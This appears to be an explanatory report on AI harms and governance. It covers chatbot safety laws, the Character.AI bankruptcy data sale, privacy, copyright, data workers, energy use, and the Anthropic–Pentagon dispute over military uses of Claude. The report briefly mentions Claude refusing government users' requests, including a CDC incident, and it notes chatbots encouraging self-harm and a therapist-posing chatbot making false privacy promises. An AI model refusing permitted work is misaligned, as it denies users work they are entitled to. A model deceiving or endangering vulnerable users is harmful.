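On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced plans for a Community Safety Report. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the first edition will appear in early 2027 and cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. The company has not listed the measurements it will include, so it could leave out missed crisis referrals or errors in estimating users' ages.

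Dependence is not the report's main subject either. OpenAI uses "community safety" mostly when discussing violence against others, and *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) begins with mass shootings and bombing attempts. The October announcement had a similar focus. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes new limits on practical weapons information for teenagers and on details of past attacks for everyone. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone.

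Gizmodo reports that if a user threatens another person, OpenAI's reviewers read the conversation and may tell the police, but if users talk about hurting themselves, the model is supposed to respond with sympathy and direct them to help. This spares people in distress a visit from armed officers, but it also relies heavily on the model's reply, which is where the institute found failures.

### California's companion chatbot law

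California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which probably includes general chatbots with a memory as well as services like Character.AI. It excludes customer service bots. A separate California law, SB 253, governs corporate climate disclosure.

Operators must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to a crisis service, and they must publish it. They must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027, they must report each year how many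 crisis referrals they made.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Unlike victims under Colorado's AI law, they don't depend on an attorney general to act.

The specific duties are weaker than the right to sue. By OpenAI's figures, a reminder after three hours would reach fewer than one in fifty teenagers on ChatGPT, though that group may include those who most need it. The protections for minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age, which gives a careless company a reason not to find out. A count of referrals doesn't show how many people should have received one but didn't. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reminders for users of any age but leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

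In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Character.AI went further than the law required that year by ending open-ended chats for under-18s. OpenAI opposes keeping teenagers off AI. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* compares this to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until adulthood, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week.

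That is a good argument against banning chatbots entirely, but a much weaker one against banning romantic characters, since a pupil doesn't need them for algebra homework. OpenAI also accepts in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that responsibility should not fall mainly on parents or young people. By that standard, a chatbot should respond safely on its own, with alerts to parents only as a backup.

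### Who gets the chats when a company fails

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The lawsuits were part of the reason, but Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that the company also spent far more running its chatbots than it earned.

The most sensitive asset Character.AI put up for sale was its users' conversations. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale would also include location data and Character.AI's internal risk scores for users it had flagged, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected,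 partly because the company had promised users that it would not sell their data.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard sale contract included none of the nine conditions the states had earlier set for the data. The Justice Department's bankruptcy official also asked for an independent privacy adviser. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

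Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid of over $32 million. The company was one day old when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the deal as the sale of a working service rather than of data, and says the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

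The promise about minors may not protect users who have turned 18 since writing their chats, or children who claimed to be adults, because neither group has under-18 accounts. The states had asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors, whatever their age now.

The buyer also gets the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argues that the company may have had no legal right to some of the data used to build them, and that the court should settle this before any sale. One chatbot posing as a therapist had promised testers that their words would stay private. Jones's concern has a precedent in a 2022 case, in which the Federal Trade Commission made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete the data it had unlawfully collected from young children and the algorithms it had built with that data.

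### Personal data

The Character.AI dispute would be different in the EU, where companies have a firm legal duty to protect privacy. The OECD and UNESCO name privacy as a principle, and NIST includes it among its twelve risks, but the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets regulators fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A developer that trains a model on personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. It must tell people what it does with their data, collect no more than it needs, and assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. People can ask the developer to give them a copy of their data, correct it or delete it. The developer usually has 72 hours to report a leak to the regulator.

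Personal data is difficult to delete once a model has learned from it, because no single place in the model holds one person's details. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in December 2024 that a developer can treat a model as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it. It added that unlawful training may also affect whether another company can lawfully use the model.

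Data protection law can address some harm to users. In 2025 Italy's regulator fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly because it had no effective way to keep children out. But the law applies only where the failure involves personal data, and a chatbot can encourage self-harm without collecting any data unlawfully.

Protecting users can reduce their privacy. ChatGPT uses an account's behaviour to estimate whether the user is a teenager, and an adult whom it misclassifies may have to prove their age through an outside identity company. OpenAI also has people read conversations to identify threats. Tech Policy Press questions whether safety and privacy always conflict, and some protections don't reduce privacy. Break reminders for all users, for example, don't require estimating anyone's age.

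Reports to the police are harder to reconcile with privacy. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, while its *Trust & transparency* records 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of the year. The company has not disclosed how many reports led to charges or proved mistaken. In one case it cited, Brazilian police held a farmer for 54 days after he allegedly discussed killing his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI supplied only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the child's life, but a court would need both sides of the conversation to judge it.

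### Creative work

Developers train models on books, pictures, music and journalism, often without the creators' permission. This can harm creators because developers copy their work without payment, and the resulting model may then compete with them. Copyright law deals mainly with the copying.

The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model, not only the most capable, to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice turns the first duty into five commitments:

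1. Write the policy down, keep it up to date and make someone responsible for it.
2. Collect only material that is lawfully accessible, without getting around paywalls, and skip known piracy sites.
3. Obey machine-readable signals from rights holders who don't want their work used for training.
4. Use safeguards against outputs that illegally copy protected work, and forbid such copying in the terms of service.
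5. Give rights holders a contact and a way to complain.

Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety, but both still have to obey the Act.

The third commitment puts most of the work on creators. A novelist can block crawlers from her own website but not from a fan site that has copied her first chapter. The public summary won't help her much either, since it lists the largest sources rather than individual works.

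American rules come mostly from lawsuits. In June 2025, a federal judge decided that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In a case against Meta that same week, another judge thought competition from large amounts of AI-written work could be a strong argument for authors, but ruled for Meta because the authors had not proved it. An illustrator whose style a model imitates has a weaker claim than the authors in either case, because copyright protects particular works, not styles.

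### Data workers

People who label training data, rate a model's answers and read disturbing conversations can suffer low pay, insecure work and psychological injury. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label text for OpenAI, including descriptions of child abuse and torture. Better-paid staff can be harmed too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

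No major AI law gives developers a specific duty towards these workers. The OECD's voluntary due diligence guidance would call on a developer to use its influence over a contractor that mistreats them. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, has voluntary guidelines from 2022 that recommend paying at least a local living wage, testing a task on a small scale first, and giving workers clear instructions and a way to raise problems.

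The contractor is usually the legal employer, and the law of the country where the work takes place applies. Workers have begun to challenge this. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal held that content moderators hired through a contractor could sue Meta in Kenya. The EU's due diligence law could make very large companies check their suppliers, but not before 2029.

### Energy and water

A single text request to a chatbot uses little electricity. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini took 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. At that rate, a billion requests a day would draw an average of 10 megawatts. The estimate leaves out training and the water that power stations use. An AI agent that works for hours also uses far more electricity than a single reply does.

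The effects are also concentrated in particular places. Data centres, including many that have little to do with AI, used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. People near a new data centre may face higher bills or pressure on the water supply even if they never use a chatbot.

UNESCO has the strongest wording on environmental harm. It calls on governments and businesses to assess and reduce AI's carbon footprint, energy use and mining impact, and not to use AI where the environmental damage would be disproportionate. This guidance is not legally binding. The EU AI Act is binding but requires much less. Developers must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the figure to the AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it or stay below a limit. Separate EU energy rules require larger data centres to report their electricity and water use each year.

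Companies tend to treat energy as a supply issue. For example, the policy agenda OpenAI (2026) published in June lists youth protection under safety but energy under infrastructure.

### Why coverage is uneven

| Harm | Who bears it | Main binding rule | Example of a text that only names it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence and self-harm | Users and their families | State companion chatbot laws | NIST's list |
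| Loss of privacy | Users and people in the data | GDPR | OECD principles |
| Copying of creative work | Authors, artists, publishers | Copyright law and the EU AI Act | NIST's list |
| Mistreatment of data workers | Workers, often abroad | Labour law where they work | OECD guidance |
| Energy and water use | Neighbours and the general public | Energy and environmental law | UNESCO recommendation |

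Duties tend to be firmest for harms whose victims can sue. A publisher owns the copyright in a book, can prove that a developer copied it and can pay lawyers. A bereaved parent has an obvious loss but has to prove what caused it. A household with a slightly higher electricity bill has lost too little to justify a lawsuit and can't trace the loss to one model.

Companies have some commercial reason to protect their users, who can leave if they dislike how a chatbot treats their data. A labeller in Nairobi or a family living beside a data centre is not a customer and cannot apply that pressure. Even for users, it is not always enough, because people who have become dependent on a chatbot are the least likely to leave.

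### Should other laws handle these harms?

There is a strong case for leaving limits on AI's energy use to environmental regulators. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether the electricity ran a chatbot or a steelworks, so a carbon price or a water permit should cover both. A special limit for AI would also lead to disputes over which servers count. An AI law can still usefully require disclosure, because only the developer knows how much energy a particular model uses.

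Courts have long experience deciding what counts as copyright infringement, and a separate AI rule could contradict their rulings. But courts can't help authors who don't know that an AI developer used their work, which is a reason to require better records of training data.

The argument is weaker for data workers, because the developer often sets the price and the deadline from another country. A Kenyan labour inspector can visit the contractor but can't change a contract written in California.

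Legal protection is weakest for users harmed by chatbots. Product liability law applies to chatbots, as the Character.AI cases suggested, but it usually helps only after someone has been hurt. The family then has to show that the chatbot caused the harm, rather than an existing illness or trouble at school. Even if the family has a good case, the company may have run out of money. Anyone who had not settled with Character.AI before October 2026 would have had to join its other creditors.

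## Military and government uses

A developer that catches a fraudster can close the account and call the police, but it has no such option when the customer is the police, an intelligence agency or an army. Deliberate harm normally counts as misuse, but armies exist partly to cause it, and international law permits some of it. The state also writes and interprets the law, and often keeps the facts secret.

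Suppose a police force compares faces from street cameras with a list of wanted people. It could use the same software, cameras and staff to look for an abducted child or for everyone who attended a peaceful protest. A usage policy that only requires customers to obey the law would permit both searches if national law does. Protesters who object may have to take their complaint to the same police force.

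Account monitoring doesn't help much either. Military and intelligence agencies run models on classified systems, where the developer usually can't read what users type.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including by private contractors. The legal reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

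The exemption ends when someone uses the system for another purpose. A program that recognises people in drone footage is outside the Act while only the army uses it, but the Act applies if the police later use it to investigate burglaries. The Act doesn't define national security, so a government could avoid the Act by calling its surveillance of environmental activists security work. Courts can review that description, and human rights law still applies, but the activists would first have to find out about the surveillance.

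Ordinary police work does come under the Act. It bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar tools to identify people from a distance in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

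A country must first pass a law allowing such searches, and the police need approval from a court or an independent authority for each one. In an emergency, the police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours.

The ban covers only live identification. The Act permits police to run the same software on recorded footage but classifies the system as high-risk, which brings duties that don't apply until December 2027. The ban on systems that infer people's emotions covers only workplaces and schools, so it wouldn't stop border guards from using such a system on travellers.

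Other rules have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, leaves out national defence and doesn't require countries to apply it to their national security work. Companies' own limits have therefore mattered more for military AI than for hiring or credit.

### How company limits changed

Google made the best-known promise to limit military uses of AI in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company let its Maven contract lapse and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google could still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

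In February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI uses it had ruled out. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together to support national security. Under its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out any particular use.

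Other companies made similar changes.

| Company | Earlier limit | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | Removed both limits in February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses | Removed that ban in January 2024 but kept one on developing weapons; signed a Pentagon contract for all lawful purposes in February 2026, with its own safeguards |
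| Meta | Llama's usage policy banned military uses | Made an exception for US security agencies and their contractors in November 2024, and for some allies |
| Anthropic | Ordinary usage policy, with no special terms for governments | Loosened its rules for some agencies from 2024 but kept two bans |

The companies had made these promises voluntarily and could withdraw them without penalty. They had reasons to do so besides money, since a democracy under attack has a strong claim to good technology. But the promises were meant for exactly the situation when a government had a good reason to ask for help.

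### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic's policy for defence customers allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means letting a system choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

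That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

Anthropic argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Its objection to surveillance was that AI makes things possible that existing law was never written to address. The Pentagon can already collect a great deal about people, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). A model could read all of it, which no team of analysts could do. A better model would therefore weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen its objection to surveillance.

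The Pentagon objected to the restrictions themselves. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official said the scope of the two bans was often unclear and the military couldn't negotiate each use with a supplier. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

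Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

### The government's measures

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to replace it. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal supply chain designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon then told its staff to remove Claude from all its systems within 180 days.

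OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract within hours of the deadline. Amodei told employees in a memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the work Anthropic lost.

Negotiations with Anthropic also continued. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and said "we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had written the memorandum that called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security.

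### Two courts, two results

The government had excluded Anthropic under two laws, each of which required a separate case, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic challenged one designation, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth, in a federal court in California. It challenged the other, made under a 2018 law on supply chain security, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

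In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system.

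Much of the case concerned whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter the model. But Anthropic showed that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government didn't rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

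Lin also ruled against Anthropic on some points, including its argument that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She stressed that the Pentagon can choose any supplier it likes, but in her view it broke the law by going far beyond that choice.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war (D.C. Circuit order, described in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

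Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarises the majority's reasons. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. They left the president and the secretary of war to weigh the risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

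The courts disagreed partly about what Claude's refusals show. In California, the government repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin treated this as a fault that Anthropic had quickly worked to fix. A military planner could reasonably worry that a model might refuse an order, even if its maker had fixed every earlier refusal. But that worry applies to other companies' models too, so it doesn't by itself explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

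The cases also covered different measures. Lin had to consider the orders to other agencies and the ban on unrelated business, which are much harder to defend than a decision to keep one product out of military systems.

### Where the dispute stands

Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them, but it can't make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Lin's final order permanently blocks the measures she reviewed.

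On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

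Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain the Pentagon's classified work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials expected to move all of that work off Anthropic's models by October. Once the Pentagon has retrained its staff and rebuilt its software around other models, it has little reason to switch back.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

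The main argument for the government is that the president and Congress should decide how the country fights, because voters elect them and can hold them accountable, while Anthropic is unelected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. If each supplier set its own rules, a commander might also have to remember which tasks each model could be used for.

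The uncertainty would be worst if a supplier could make decisions during an operation. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time before making an exception to either ban. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Democratic control of the armed forces gives elected leaders the right to decide how to use force, but it doesn't obviously entitle them to any particular company's help. If a contractor refuses to build a prison, the government can hire another builder. Anthropic's bans worked in much the same way, as contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

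A promise to limit AI to "all lawful uses" also leaves more to the executive than the phrase suggests, and it prevents little harm where the law barely restricts a use. American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon wrote it and can change it. Congress has passed no general law on using AI to analyse data about Americans that agencies already hold.

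The government has a stronger case for overriding a company's refusal when it has fewer good alternatives. If only one company had a model good enough to stop incoming missiles, its refusal would be close to a veto. Congress has provided for shortages of essential goods through the Defense Production Act, but it is unsettled whether that law could force a company to remove safeguards from a model.

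The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic in this dispute, so the refusal lost the company a customer and probably prevented little. Those alternatives also weaken the government's claim that it needed such broad measures. A lasting limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons would have to bind every supplier and the agencies themselves, and only a legislature can impose one.

### Reports about strikes in Iran

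Much military work also fell outside the two bans. McNamee, summarising a *Washington Post* report based on unnamed sources, writes that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System during the US campaign in Iran. The data company Palantir built the system, which grew out of the programme that Google left in 2018. The system reportedly suggested targets and ranked them in real time, and the military kept using Claude after the ban on its use while it waited for a replacement. According to Fox News, the US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says that humans make the final decisions.

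One of the strikes hit a school in Minab and reportedly killed around 120 children. The Future of Life Institute mentions a reported link between Anthropic and the strike. When journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role, he admitted he didn't know how the military had used the system. He added that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

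These reports don't establish that Claude helped select the school, or show how carefully a human checked the target before approving it. An officer with an hour to check a suggested target can look for signs of a school, but one with hundreds of suggestions and a few seconds for each may simply approve them. Either officer would satisfy a rule that only requires a human to decide. Anthropic can't tell which happened because it has no access to the records.

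### How the AI Safety Index treats military use

The institute added an indicator called "Military Use of AI" to its July 2026 AI Safety Index. It covers how companies govern the use of their systems in life-and-death decisions. The seven reviewers considered it with eight other indicators under "current harms" and gave each company one grade for the whole area.

The reviewers saw the industry's move into military work as a growing risk. They noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had gradually dropped earlier bans and joined xAI and the French company Mistral in seeking defence contracts. Chinese companies also face US allegations of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

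Their sharpest published criticism was of Anthropic, for "questionable military engagements", including the reported link to Minab. In the index's main recommendations, it was also the only company advised to strengthen its safeguards for military use. Yet it got the highest grade for current harms, a B-, compared with a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and an F for xAI and Mistral. Because the nine indicators share one grade, readers can't tell how much military work counted against any company.

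The criticism may partly reflect how much is known about each company. Anthropic's dispute produced thousands of pages of court records and many news stories, while a company that quietly accepts the Pentagon's terms leaves reviewers much less to examine.

### How governments use AI on their own people

Civilian agencies can also do serious harm with AI, for example by tracking political opponents. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed how 135 countries govern AI, including its use in public services. Researchers in every region collected more than 68,000 pieces of data covering November 2023 to September 2025.

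The index scores each country out of 100. It has 17 indicators on government policies, which record whether a rule is binding and whether there is a budget and a plan to carry it out. Five more cover the work of civil society groups, and 15 cover wider conditions in the country. Under a final indicator, a country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government has itself used AI systems that pose an "unacceptable risk", the label often given to the practices the EU bans.

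This indicator probably misses some cases, because it depends on someone discovering the system and reporting it. A government that jails journalists may score better on it than one with a free press, though it may lose points on other indicators.

The index also shows a wide gap between written commitments and protection. Of the 135 governments, 126 have made some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score is only about 35. The researchers found evidence that governments were carrying out the policies in force in 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. Only 28 countries have independent oversight bodies, and fewer than one in five require their own agencies to disclose the algorithms they use. Adams and colleagues also conclude that governments treat AI safety mainly as a technical problem and neglect harm to people. A country with a safety framework can therefore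 still let its police use facial recognition in secret.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under a UN convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text.

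The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Countries normally decide by consensus under this convention, so one government can block a text that all the others support.

Like Anthropic and the Pentagon, the experts will face the problem of how much a person must know and decide before a machine attacks. Existing law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use, but it doesn't specify how long an officer must spend checking a target that a computer has suggested.
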